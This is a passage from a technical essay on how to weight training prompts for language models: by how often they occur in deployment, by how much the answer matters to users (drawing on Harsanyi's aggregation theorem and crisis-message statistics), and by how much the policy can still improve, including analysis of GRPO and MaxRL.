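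A DPO training example consists of a prompt $x$, two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a label $b$ for the better one. Any of these may be distributed differently in deployment, so IW-DPO gives the whole example one weight:

$$w = \frac{p_{\text{deployment}}(x, y_1, y_2, b)}{p_{\text{training}}(x, y_1, y_2, b)}$$

The developer therefore doesn't have to know whether the prompts, the responses or the preferences have shifted, but does need a small validation set that represents deployment.

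Lodkaew and colleagues run the training and validation examples through the current policy and reduce each one to its DPO loss (IW-DPO-L) or to the rewards of its two responses (IW-DPO-R). They do this because estimating a ratio of probabilities over whole texts would be very hard. They then use a standard method to estimate how common each value is in the validation set relative to the training set, and use that ratio as the example's weight. Training alternates between computing weights and updating the policy.

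This shortcut loses information about prompt type. In IW-DPO-L, a recipe request and a tax question with the same loss get the same weight, even if recipes are common in deployment and tax questions are rare. The weights approximate $d(x)/q(x)$ only to the extent that losses or rewards happen to differ between types.

They tested the method in three scenarios, each with a training set that mixed relevant and irrelevant examples:

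- helpful and harmless responses mixed with helpful but harmful ones, for a model that should be harmless;
- science prompts mixed with science fiction prompts, for a science assistant;
- preference labels from Indian culture mixed with labels from American culture, for users in India.

Overall, IW-DPO improved the win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons a model wins, by about 4% over standard DPO. The culture scenario improved less than the other two. Performance fell as the shift became more severe, as one would expect if fewer relevant examples carried more of the weight. The choice of ratio estimator made no significant difference. Only the science scenario is mainly about which prompts people send, so the 4% is weak evidence for weighting prompts by how often they occur in deployment.

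### What people use assistants for

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish usage figures based on automated classifiers. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. By the end of that period, practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice, made up about 29% of messages, while writing and information-seeking made up about 24% each. Over the whole period, programming accounted for 4.2% of messages, mathematical calculation for 3% and data analysis for 0.4%.

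OpenAI has since extended the series to September 2026. In the table, the shares for seeking information come from Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026), and the other shares come from Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026). The last column is the September share divided by the July share.

| Topic of ChatGPT message | July 2024 | September 2026 | Ratio |
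|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% | 1.1 |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% | 0.6 |
| Seeking information | 16.7% | 20.2% | 1.2 |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% | 4.4 |
| Programming, mathematics and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% | 0.3 |
| Everything else | 7.6% | 16.9% | 2.2 |

Claude, Anthropic's assistant, is used for a very different mix of tasks. In its March usage report, Anthropic (2026) assigned 35% of Claude.ai conversations to computer and mathematical occupations. Anthropic sorts conversations by occupation and OpenAI sorts messages by topic, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but that probably doesn't explain a gap between 35% and less than 5%. A developer who weighted prompts by another company's usage could get some weights wrong by a factor of seven.

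The published shares also omit some usage. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only individual accounts, excluding enterprise customers and the coding agent Codex, and OpenAI warns that it probably understates business and technical use. The estimates also vary even with the same classifier instructions. Search Engine Journal found that the share for seeking information in June 2025 was 18.3% in the newer series and about 24% in the 2025 paper. An importance weight based on the 2025 paper's figure would be about 30% larger than one based on the newer figure.

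Commercial developers rarely publish the make-up of their training prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much those prompts differ from real use. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS*, treat this gap as a serious limit on models and propose a form of importance sampling to narrow it. The training mixes in published research can be very different from real use. Wu and colleagues trained only on programming contests, financial tables, mathematics and a number puzzle. Even if contest problems count as ordinary programming questions, these tasks correspond to only about 7.6% of ChatGPT messages in the 2025 study. Reweighting could not make that mix match a general assistant's use, because it contains no prompts like the other 92% of messages.

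A lopsided mix isn't necessarily a mistake, since training on mathematics may also improve answers to budgeting questions. Training mostly on mathematics could even be the fastest way to raise the policy's average quality over real use. Frequency weighting sets the value of an improvement on each prompt, but the prompts with the most weight may not be the best ones to train on.

### Use follows ability

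How often a prompt occurs in deployment depends partly on the model. People stop asking for things it does badly, so those requests get less weight in training, and the model has less chance to improve at them.

Suppose 1,000 people need help with task A and 1,000 with task B. The model succeeds 80% of the time on A and 20% on B, and people ask in proportion to its success, so 800 ask about A and 200 about B. Frequency weighting gives A four times the weight of B, although equal numbers of people need help with each. The live test can also miss an improvement. At the start, 680 of the 1,000 requests (68%) get a good answer. If success on B rises to 30%, 300 people ask about B and 90 of them get a good answer. Now 730 of 1,100 requests (66%) succeed. The model has improved and more people get help, but the average quality of an interaction has fallen.

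A short test would miss this effect, because people need time to change what they ask. In a longer test, a company could count good answers instead of averaging over requests, and the count would correctly rise from 680 to 730. But a one-point rise in success on A still adds more good answers than the same rise on B, because more people already ask about A. To give the two needs equal weight, developers would have to estimate how often people would ask about each if the model answered everything equally well.

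There is good evidence that usage changes when a model gains a new function, but the evidence for gradual improvements is mixed. Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of messages involving images and other media jumped in April 2025, after ChatGPT gained new image generation. The spike faded, but the share stayed higher than before. Messages per user also grew over time in every sign-up cohort. They attribute this growth partly to better models and partly to people slowly discovering uses for what the models could already do.

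Their satisfaction data fit less well. An automated classifier judged from users' next messages whether each interaction had gone well. Self-expression had more than seven good interactions for each bad one, and its share grew, but so did the share of media, which had the lowest ratio, 1.7. Technical help had a ratio of 2.7 and its share shrank, perhaps because programmers moved to coding tools outside ChatGPT. Anthropic also reports coding tasks moving from Claude.ai to products built on its API. If better coding ability caused these moves, the measured share of coding fell while ability rose.

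iAfrica's *Anthropic Economic Index Finds AI Use Concentrated in Coding* relates Anthropic's view that use clusters in areas where Claude has proved itself. That could be users following ability, but it could also be that programmers adopted the product early.

New users haven't yet learned what a model does badly, so their requests may reflect people's needs better than those of experienced users. In Anthropic's data, 44% of the newest users' conversations were about personal matters, compared with 38% for people who had signed up a year earlier. People may have given up on asking personal questions, but it's equally possible that the earlier users were different from the start. Anthropic also notes that it can't observe users who left.

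Surveys are another way to check whether heavy use reflects need. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes a study in which data analysis made up 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions, modestly more than its estimated 27.6% share of their working time. The scientists surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to research results than data analysis. Weights based on sessions would therefore favour an activity that these scientists considered less important.

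### Rare, shifting and manipulated requests

A request that makes up one message in 100,000 gets a hundred-thousandth of the weight, even if a bad answer could kill someone. It may not appear in training at all, since a random sample of 10,000 real prompts has about a 90% chance of containing no such request.

The mix of requests can also change quickly. Anthropic (2026) found that tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. A developer who sampled prompts from a single week could badly misjudge how common some requests are, but averaging over a year removes most of this error.

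Averaging doesn't remove longer trends, but their effect may be tolerable. Suppose a developer matched 1,000 prompts to ChatGPT use in July 2024 and reweighted them for September 2026 by the ratios in the table. The effective sample size would fall to about 685, and changes within topics would lower it further. Most of the drop from 1,000 to 685 comes from media and the mixed last row, so adding new prompts in those two areas would recover much of the loss.

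When developers don't trust any forecast of the shift, they can train for the worst case among distributions close to their training data. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) does this for changes in preferences. In its experiments, on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, standard DPO did worse when the rewards used for evaluation differed from those used in training. The same idea could apply to prompt shares, but average quality would be somewhat lower if the shift never came.

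People could also change the shares on purpose. A company might flood an assistant with questions about its own product so that developers train more on them. ChatGPT users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. At that volume, raising a topic's share from nothing to 1% would take about 180 million messages a week, but doubling the share of a request that makes up one message in a million would take only another 18,000 a week. This concern is based on incentives rather than a known case. Flooding would also have a limited effect, because it changes how much a prompt counts but not which answers earn a high reward. Filtering out automated traffic would make flooding harder.

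### Messages, conversations or people

The phrase "a random real interaction" doesn't specify what counts as one interaction. If it means a message, someone who sends 60 messages a day counts 60 times as much as someone who sends one. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that people send about 50% more messages a day after six months of use. Counting by message therefore gives long-term users more weight, and people are more likely to keep using a model that already serves them well.

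Heavy users have more interactions to improve, so better answers help them more often. This is a fair reason to weight prompts by frequency if the aim is to improve the quality of a random interaction. If the aim is to improve the experience of a random user, each message should count in inverse proportion to the number of messages its sender writes. Chatterji and colleagues drew samples of both kinds from about 130,000 users. One contained 1.58 million messages and represented people in proportion to how much they wrote, while the other took no more than six messages from each person. Developers who want a cap for fairness could likewise limit how many training prompts they take from each user.

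The product people use also affects the weights. Anthropic reports that the median conversation that produces a blog post or article in Claude's chat and office tools takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. If every message counts equally, the chat version gets 13 times as much weight for the same kind of output. Counting conversations instead gives the two equal weight, but it also gives building an app the same weight as getting an explanation, even though the app typically involves more than 15 times as much text in work conversations.

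## Weighting by how much the outcome matters to users

Weighting by stakes gives a prompt more weight when the answer matters more to the person asking. A wrong dose of medicine can put someone in hospital, while a bad synonym wastes a few seconds, so a question about safe doses gets more weight than a request for a synonym, even if people ask both equally often. Frequency weighting would give them the same weight.

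### Frequency times stakes

Suppose a bad response to prompt $x$ leaves the user with utility $B_x$ and a good one with $B_x + s(x)$. If the policy's pass rate on the prompt is $p_x$, the expected utility of a request drawn at random from deployment is

$$\sum_x d(x)\big[B_x + s(x)\,p_x\big] = \sum_x d(x)\,s(x)\,p_x + \text{constant}$$

Each prompt's pass rate therefore counts in proportion to its deployment share $d(x)$ times its stakes $s(x)$. This requires the prompt weight $w(x) = d(x)\,s(x)/q(x)$, where $q(x)$ is the prompt's training share. If the training shares already match deployment, the weight is just $s(x)$. These weights assume rewards of 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one. If the rewards were already utilities on a common scale, multiplying by $s(x)$ would count the stakes twice.

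The argument for this rule is that a shared policy has to trade gains on some requests against losses on others. Suppose an update raises the pass rate by 2 points on a type of request that makes up 10% of use and has stakes of 1, but lowers it by 1 point on a type that makes up 0.1% of use and has stakes of 500. The gain is 200 times the loss if only frequency counts, but with stakes included, users gain 0.002 in utility and lose 0.005. Weights proportional to $d(x)\,s(x)$ agree with expected utility on every such trade, and any other weights would favour some update that leaves users worse off on average.

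Weighting by stakes alone, $w(x) = s(x)/q(x)$, ignores how many people are affected. Suppose one request in 10 million concerns a rare drug interaction, with stakes of 1,000, and one in 10,000 concerns the deadline for appealing a benefits decision, with stakes of 50. Weighting by stakes alone makes the drug question count 20 times as much as the deadline question, whereas weighting by frequency times stakes makes the deadline question count 50 times as much as the drug question.

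Stakes also depend on who is asking. A question about how many painkillers are dangerous may come from a student or from someone planning to take them, and the policy receives the same text either way. The prompt's stakes, $s(x)$, are therefore an average over the people who send it. If one sender in 500 is at risk, with stakes of 10,000, and the rest have stakes of 1, then $s(x)$ is about 21.

### Harsanyi's theorem

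The formula adds up benefits to different people, and that needs an argument. The economist John Harsanyi supplied the best-known one. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived the sum from conditions on how to rank risky prospects. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the conditions of this *aggregation theorem* for a fixed population:

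- for each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for that person obeys the axioms of expected utility theory;
- the overall ranking of prospects obeys the same axioms;
- if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The overall ranking must then follow a weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities, $\sum_i a_i\,\mathbb{E}[u_i]$, with positive weights $a_i$.

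A proof for two people by Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, shows where the addition comes from. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each has a utility of 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. The overall value is 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts. Ann's utility for an apple is $a$ and Bob's for a strawberry is $b$. Let $X$ be the overall value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and consider two coin tosses:

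- on heads Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry, and on tails both get coconuts;
- on heads Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut, and on tails Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

Each person has the same chances under both tosses, so the tosses are equally good overall. Now let $w_A$ be the overall value of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob, and $w_B$ the value of the reverse. For Ann, an apple is as good as a probability $a$ of a banana and otherwise a coconut, so an apple for her and a coconut for Bob has overall value $a\,w_A$. By the same reasoning, Bob's strawberry is worth $b\,w_B$. Equating the two tosses gives $\tfrac12 X = \tfrac12(a\,w_A + b\,w_B)$, and so

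$$X = a\,w_A + b\,w_B$$

The theorem supports adding, but it doesn't determine the weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, which in this example need only be positive and add up to 1. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted sum. Giving every person's benefit equal weight requires a way to tell when two benefits are equal, and then a further argument.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark also objected that the utilities in the theorem come from preferences between gambles, so a sum of them need not be a sum of well-being. Someone who would give up a lot to avoid a small risk of bad advice may just dislike risk. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory supplied one, which would make this mostly a dispute about words.

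### Comparing benefits between people

Gambles can show how much different outcomes matter to a single person. Suppose someone would accept a guaranteed bad recipe to avoid a 1% chance of bad tax advice, but not to avoid any smaller chance. Getting good tax advice then matters 100 times as much to them as getting a good recipe.

Gambles can't be used to compare the value of one person's tax question with that of another person's recipe, because each person's utility scale has its own arbitrary unit. Harsanyi's *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) distinguishes comparing how well off two people are from comparing how much each would gain. Adding up utilities requires only comparisons of gains, because each person's zero point drops out, just as a prompt's offset drops out of the gradient.

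The economist Lionel Robbins was the most influential critic of comparing utility between people. Mises Wire points out that he didn't call such comparisons meaningless in his 1938 article on the subject, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (reprinted as Robbins, 1997), although many readers think he called them that. In the article, he describes the practical implications of his disagreement with the economist Roy Harrod as "very slender".

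Harsanyi's answer assumes that the same psychological laws apply to everyone. A person's utility depends on their circumstances and on traits shaped by genes, education and experience. If we knew the laws and the traits, we could calculate anyone's utility. We know both poorly, so our comparisons are often mistaken, especially between people from very different cultures, but they still have meaning. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* also defends such comparisons, drawing on Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice, which could serve as a common unit.

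Harsanyi thought it fairly easy to compare people's ordinary pleasures and calamities, and perhaps impossible to compare their enjoyment of esoteric art. This is encouraging for prompt weights, because the largest would go to prompts about poisonings, debts and medical emergencies, where people mostly agree that the stakes are high. Ranking a prompt about a poem against one about a chess problem is much harder, but their weights are probably small enough that mistakes would do little damage.

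### Measuring stakes

The preference data developers already collect are a poor guide to stakes, because a choice doesn't show how much the outcome matters to the person choosing. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, take average utility across users as the target, citing Harsanyi's theorem, and show that standard reward learning can miss it. In their example, the alternative has a utility of 0 for everyone, 70% of users slightly prefer an option, giving it a utility of 1, and the other 30% strongly dislike it. If its utility for that 30% is −10, its average utility is −2.3. Yet about 51% of choices still favour the option, because the 70% choose it 73% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model therefore gives it a small positive reward, and would do so even if the −10 were −1,000.

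Aouad and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed data, standard reward learning weights each user by the variance of their choices, so people who always choose the same way have almost no influence. Their alternative fits only which response wins. In simulations with models of real users, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. The guarantee requires users' utilities to be spread symmetrically around the average, and in the 70–30 example they aren't. A method that follows the majority of choices would get that example wrong too.

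Money is the most convenient direct measure of how much an outcome matters. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark contains over 1,400 real programming jobs from the freelance site Upwork, worth $1 million in total, or about $700 on average. A model's share of the jobs solved can differ greatly from its share of the money. Suppose 90 jobs pay $100 each and 10 pay $5,000 each. A model that completes 80 of the cheap jobs and one of the expensive ones has solved 81% of the jobs but earned 22% of the money. If each job were weighted by its price, the ten expensive jobs would carry 85% of the total weight.

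A price reflects how long a job takes and how scarce the skill is, as well as how much the result matters. A one-line repair that saves a business may be priced far below a month of work on a feature nobody uses. The price also doesn't cover the damage that bad work can cause, such as a faulty patch that exposes customers' data. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) describes a similar benchmark whose prices are estimates. It gives a total of about $1.6 million, but its average of $306 for over 1,100 tasks implies only about $337,000. Most people also pay nothing for a single answer about a rash or a landlord, so those requests have no price.

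Prices also depend on what people can afford. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, someone earning $100,000 will pay ten times as much for the same small benefit as someone earning $10,000. *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* recounts that earlier economists used this kind of reasoning to justify progressive taxes, until Robbins showed that it relied on comparisons between people and so on ethical judgements. But using raw prices also compares people, because it treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone. If the developer knows each buyer's income, dividing the price by it is probably more accurate.

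Developers can instead ask experts to rate severity, which also works for unpaid requests, but it is hard to decide how much weight each rating should get. Suppose 89% of prompts are minor, 10% serious and 1% grave. Scoring the levels 1, 2 and 3 gives the grave prompts 2.7% of the total weight, while scoring them 1, 10 and 100 gives them 35%. The experts may agree on every rating and still have no view on which set of scores is right. Automated raters also introduce errors. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that when ChatGPT failed to block content it should have blocked, the usual reason was that a classifier had underestimated the content's severity.

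Another option is to compare responses across prompts, which Sun and colleagues propose mainly for statistical reasons. Their reward model takes a numerical representation of the prompt and response together as input, so mathematically the two responses can answer different prompts. Such a comparison concerns how well off two people end up, but a weight based on stakes requires the difference in outcome between a good and a bad response to the same prompt. Harsanyi shows that if levels of well-being are comparable between people on a cardinal scale, differences are too. Judges would therefore have to place the good and bad outcomes for both prompts on one scale.

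Large ratios would be hard to measure this way. In the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 3 already means that judges prefer the better outcome about 95% of the time. If a wrong dose is 1,000 units worse than a dull greeting, every judge will agree, and the data will look the same as for a gap of 20. Recovering the full gap would take a chain of over 300 intermediate outcomes, each about 3 units from the next.

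*Preferences over preferences* ask about differences directly. In Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, a labeller sees two choices, A over B and C over D, and marks the stronger one. The pairs can come from different prompts. If the preference for A over B is stronger, then

$$r(A) - r(B) > r(C) - r(D)$$

Training pushes the gap for the stronger preference above the gap for the weaker one. The weaker gap is only a fixed reference, because otherwise the model could reduce its loss by reversing the weaker preference. Chittepu and colleagues chose comparisons because people give inconsistent numerical ratings of strength, even when they agree which response is better.

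The experiments used language models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. In the main experiments, the strength labels came from differences between the scores that other language models gave the responses. When every preference appeared equally often as the stronger of a pair, the 3-billion-parameter model was about 8 percentage points more accurate at predicting choices than the nearest baseline, but it did worse on strong preferences. When preferences were paired at random, strong ones appeared more often as the stronger of a pair, and the differences between the model's rewards followed the original score differences more closely.

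Random pairing is a mild form of stakes weighting. The strongest preference is always the stronger of its pair, and a median one is half the time, so the strongest counts about twice as often, whether it is 3 or 3,000 times as strong as the median. The method also caps the reference gap, because training became unstable without a limit. Both features make the method unsuitable for very large stakes in its current form. The labels measure how much better one response is than another, which can differ from how much the difference matters to a user. A terrible joke and a brilliant one may be further apart in quality than two answers about a dose, even when the dose matters more to the user.

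### Messages from people in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often users show signs of suicidal thinking, psychosis or mania. These estimates can be used to calculate how high the stakes of such messages would have to be for them to carry as much weight as all other messages combined. If they make up a share $p$ of all messages, their average stakes would have to be $(1-p)/p$ times the average of the rest.

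| Sign | Counted by | Share | Break-even stakes ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts or intent, explicit or implicit | Messages | 0.05% | about 2,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent, explicit | Weekly users | 0.15% | about 670 |
| Psychosis or mania | Messages | 0.01% | about 10,000 |
| Psychosis or mania | Weekly users | 0.07% | about 1,400 |

The categories overlap, so their shares can't simply be added. *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so the 0.15% who express suicidal thoughts amount to over a million people a week.

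A ratio of 2,000 seems hard to reach even when lives are at risk, because the benefits of ordinary answers add up too. Suppose a good ordinary answer saves five minutes compared with a bad one, and preventing a death saves 40 years. One death prevented is then worth about 4.2 million good ordinary answers. To reach a ratio of 2,000, good responses would have to prevent one death for every 2,100 messages with suicidal signs. At 18 billion messages a week, ChatGPT's volume in July 2025, that would be about 4,300 deaths a week, or more than 220,000 a year, which seems far too high. At a tenth of that rate, the ratio would be 200, and these messages would carry 9% of the total weight. That is less than half, but about 180 times what frequency alone would give them. The calculation is only a rough guide, because it ignores suffering short of death and every benefit of ordinary answers except time.

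The shares are also uncertain. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the estimates a lot, because a detector for rare events can flag more ordinary messages than real cases. Suppose 0.05% of messages are real cases, and a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. It will flag about 0.145% of messages, and 69% of those will be false alarms. If every flagged message gets a weight of 2,000, most of the extra weight will go to false alarms, such as song lyrics, crime fiction and figures of speech like "dying of boredom".

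### When a few prompts dominate

Stakes weights can shrink the effective sample size far more than frequency weights do. Suppose 5 of 10,000 training prompts drawn from real use come from people in crisis, and each of those 5 gets a weight of 2,000 while the rest get a weight of 1. The effective sample size falls to about 20, and any error in scoring the responses to those 5 prompts would affect the whole policy.

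As with the editing prompts, the remedy is to collect more crisis prompts. If they make up 5,000 of a set of 10,000, every prompt can have the same weight. OpenAI's work with more than 170 clinicians suggests that this is feasible for a large developer. The clinicians wrote ideal responses, analysed the model's answers or rated their safety. By OpenAI's own automated ratings, 91% of the updated GPT-5's responses met the company's standards on a test of over 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the earlier version. Clinicians who judged whether responses in sensitive conversations were desirable agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, when two people answering at random could agree half the time. Weighting these prompts heavily therefore also gives disputed judgements more influence on training.

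Expected utility recommends letting high-stakes prompts dominate training to some extent, and their dominance may not last. Suppose crisis prompts carry half the total weight and have a pass rate of 99%, against 70% for the rest, and a separate parameter sets the odds of a good response for each group. The gradients are proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0099 for the crisis prompts and 0.21 for the others, so the crisis prompts contribute less than 5% of the total gradient.

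Shared habits are a more lasting problem. For example, a policy that can't recognize a crisis might have to choose between adding a helpline number to every reply and never adding one. If the helpline number is worth 2,000 units to someone in crisis and irritates everyone else by one unit, the two options have almost exactly the same value when 0.05% of prompts come from people in crisis. If the irritation is only a tenth of a unit, then at that share the policy adds the number everywhere once the benefit exceeds about 200 units. Real models can usually recognize a crisis, but a milder version of the same pressure could make them wary of anyone who mentions feeling sad.

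### Constraints instead of weights

Any finite weight allows the policy to get worse at handling crises if it improves enough elsewhere. With stakes of 200 and a share of 0.05%, a one-point fall in the pass rate on messages with suicidal signs is offset by a rise of a tenth of a point on everything else. Many people would reject that trade. They could set a limit instead, and maximize expected utility subject to a pass rate on crisis prompts of at least $1-\varepsilon$:

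$$\max_\theta \sum_x d(x)\,s(x)\,p_x(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad p_{\text{crisis}}(\theta) \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

A common way to solve such a problem is to add an extra weight $\lambda$ on the crisis prompts, raise it while the policy misses the limit, and lower it towards zero once the policy meets the limit. The constraint still works through a weight during training, but the developer chooses an acceptable failure rate, which clinicians can discuss, instead of deciding how many recipe prompts should count as much as one crisis prompt.

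Someone still has to choose the limit, though, and a strict one can sacrifice a lot of benefit to other users. If no benefit elsewhere could justify a higher risk of a harmful reply, the safest policy might be to answer nobody. A limit that strict also conflicts with continuity, an axiom behind Harsanyi's theorem. Continuity implies that a small enough chance of a terrible outcome can be worth taking for an ordinary benefit, and people accept such chances whenever they drive to a restaurant. A moderate limit is easier to defend as a safeguard against badly estimated stakes, since it protects people in crisis even if their weight is ten times too low.

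Checking a strict limit on failures takes many tests. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 representative tests with no failures. A thousand tests with no failures would show only that the rate is below about 0.3%. OpenAI chooses hard test conversations, so the failure rates on them don't estimate the rate in real use, but they make it easier to compare one model with the next.

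OpenAI has added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for future models, alongside its existing tests for suicide and self-harm. If failing a test blocks a release, the test is a constraint outside the training objective. OpenAI also routes some sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Because a separate model has its own parameters, the crisis prompts it handles can be given more weight without reducing the weight on recipe questions. The main model must still respond well to any crisis that the routing system misses.

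## Weighting by how much the policy can still improve

A prompt's frequency and stakes determine how much a better answer is worth, but not how much training it takes to get one. If the policy already answers a prompt correctly every time, more training on it can't raise the pass rate, however common or important the prompt is. Weighting prompts by how much the policy can still improve shifts training to those where the pass rate can still rise.

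### Spending a limited budget

Training runs stop when the money or time runs out, so an hour spent on one kind of prompt can't be spent on another. Suppose a developer has 100 hours of computing left to divide between two equally common and equally important kinds of request, translations and questions about contracts. Fifty hours on translations would raise their pass rate from 97% to 98%. Fifty hours on contracts would raise theirs from 30% to 45%, and another fifty would raise it to 55%. Splitting the time evenly would raise the average pass rate by 8 points, while spending it all on contracts would raise it by 12.5.

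This argument doesn't assume that some users matter more than others, so even someone who cares only about average quality in deployment should prefer the second plan. If the two kinds of request differ in frequency or stakes, the developer can calculate the value of an hour on a prompt by multiplying the prompt's share of deployment, its stakes, and the rise in pass rate that the hour produces.

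### Headroom, learning signal and return

The rise that an hour produces is the *marginal return*, and it's easy to confuse with two quantities that are simpler to measure. *Headroom* is the gap between the current pass rate $p$ and a perfect one, or $1-p$. The *learning signal* is how strongly an update on the policy's current responses would change the parameters, which developers usually approximate by the reward spread. Four made-up prompts show how much these three quantities can differ.

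| Prompt | Pass rate | Headroom | Reward spread | Return on more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problem the policy half understands | 50% | 50 points | 0.50 | large |
| Hard problem it rarely solves | 1% | 99 points | 0.10 | perhaps large, but slow to start |
| Problem with a wrong answer in the key | 0% | 100 points | 0 | none |
| Request to guess a coin toss | 50% | 50 points | 0.50 | none |

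Developers can roughly estimate headroom and spread from the responses that training already generates. If a policy fails a problem 16 times out of 16, its pass rate could still be as high as 17% (the upper 95% limit). The return is harder to estimate because it compares the actual run with one that gave the prompt more weight. A developer could briefly train two copies of the policy and compare them, but doing so for every prompt is impractical. The comparison would also have to cover other prompts, since practice on algebra may improve answers about budgets.

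Even a perfect measure of the immediate return can mislead. Suppose a single parameter sets the odds of a right answer, as in earlier examples. One small step of gradient ascent raises the pass rate in proportion to $(p(1-p))^2$, which is about eight times as much at 50% as at 10%. Yet going from 10% to 50% takes exactly as long as going from 50% to 90%. If one prompt starts at 10% and another at 50%, both pass rates rise 40 points in that time, after which the first can still rise 50 points and the second only 10.

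### What training on right-or-wrong rewards maximizes

Most algorithms already weight prompts by something related to improvability, whether or not their designers meant them to. Damek Davis and Benjamin Recht worked out the weights for right-or-wrong rewards in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*

With such rewards, the average reward on a prompt is its pass rate $p$. The algorithm samples $M$ responses and multiplies each response's score function $u$, the direction that makes the response more probable, by a number. Suppose this number is $b_s$ for a right response and $a_s$ for a wrong one, where $s$ counts how many of the other $M-1$ responses are right. The part that right and wrong responses share, $a_s$, has no effect on average, because $u$ averages zero. The rest, $b_s - a_s$, applies only to right responses, and so multiplies $\nabla p$. Averaging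 over $s$ gives the expected update:

$$w(p)\,\nabla p, \qquad w(p) = \sum_{s=0}^{M-1} (b_s - a_s)\binom{M-1}{s} p^s (1-p)^{M-1-s}$$

The weight depends only on $p$, so it is the derivative of some function $h(p)$. By the chain rule, $h'(p)\,\nabla p$ is the gradient of $h(p)$. The algorithm therefore maximizes

$$J_h(\theta) = \sum_x q(x)\, h\big(p_x(\theta)\big)$$

REINFORCE uses $b_s = 1$ and $a_s = 0$, so its weight is 1 and $h(p) = p$, the average pass rate. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so with many samples its weight approaches $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the derivative of $h(p) = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. An algorithm that averages $u$ over only the correct responses has a weight near $1/p$, which makes $h(p)$ close to $\log p$. Heckel and colleagues point out that this analysis works only for right-or-wrong rewards. With other rewards, no function of the average reward can serve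 as $h$ for GRPO.

The choice of $h$ determines how much an improvement on one prompt counts relative to an improvement on another. Under the logarithm, raising one prompt's pass rate from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising another's from 40% to 80%. Under the plain average, the second improvement counts 40 times as much as the first.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces MaxRL, a method that moves from the plain average towards the logarithm as the number of samples grows. It starts from the expansion

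$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

Here $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ attempts all fail. One minus that chance is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. The gradient of $\log p$ is therefore the gradient of pass@1, plus half the gradient of pass@2, plus a third of the gradient of pass@3, and so on. Keeping only the first $T$ terms gives the weight

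$$w_T(p) = \frac{1-(1-p)^T}{p}$$

This weight is 1 when $T=1$ and approaches $1/p$ as $T$ grows. The algorithm needs only a small code change, which is to divide by the number of right responses instead of the total number. With $N$ samples and the usual subtraction of the mean, the algorithm optimizes the version with $T = N-1$.

A finite number of samples limits how much extra weight a hard prompt can get. At a pass rate of 1%, the ideal weights are 10 for GRPO and 100 for the logarithm, but with 16 samples they are only about 3.7 and 14. All 16 responses are wrong 85% of the time, and both algorithms then skip the prompt.

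### GRPO's two weights

Some descriptions of GRPO have it favouring very hard and very easy prompts, and others have it favouring prompts of medium difficulty. Both are correct, because they measure the weight on different things. The weight $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ multiplies $\nabla p$, and $\nabla p$ itself shrinks at the extremes. Let $g_1$ be the average of $u$ over right responses and $g_0$ its average over wrong ones. Then $\nabla p = p\,g_1$. Because $u$ averages zero overall, $p\,g_1 + (1-p)\,g_0 = 0$, and substituting this gives

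$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,(g_1 - g_0)$$

The *effective weight*, the factor on $g_1 - g_0$, is therefore $h'(p)\,p(1-p)$. For GRPO this equals $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest at one half.

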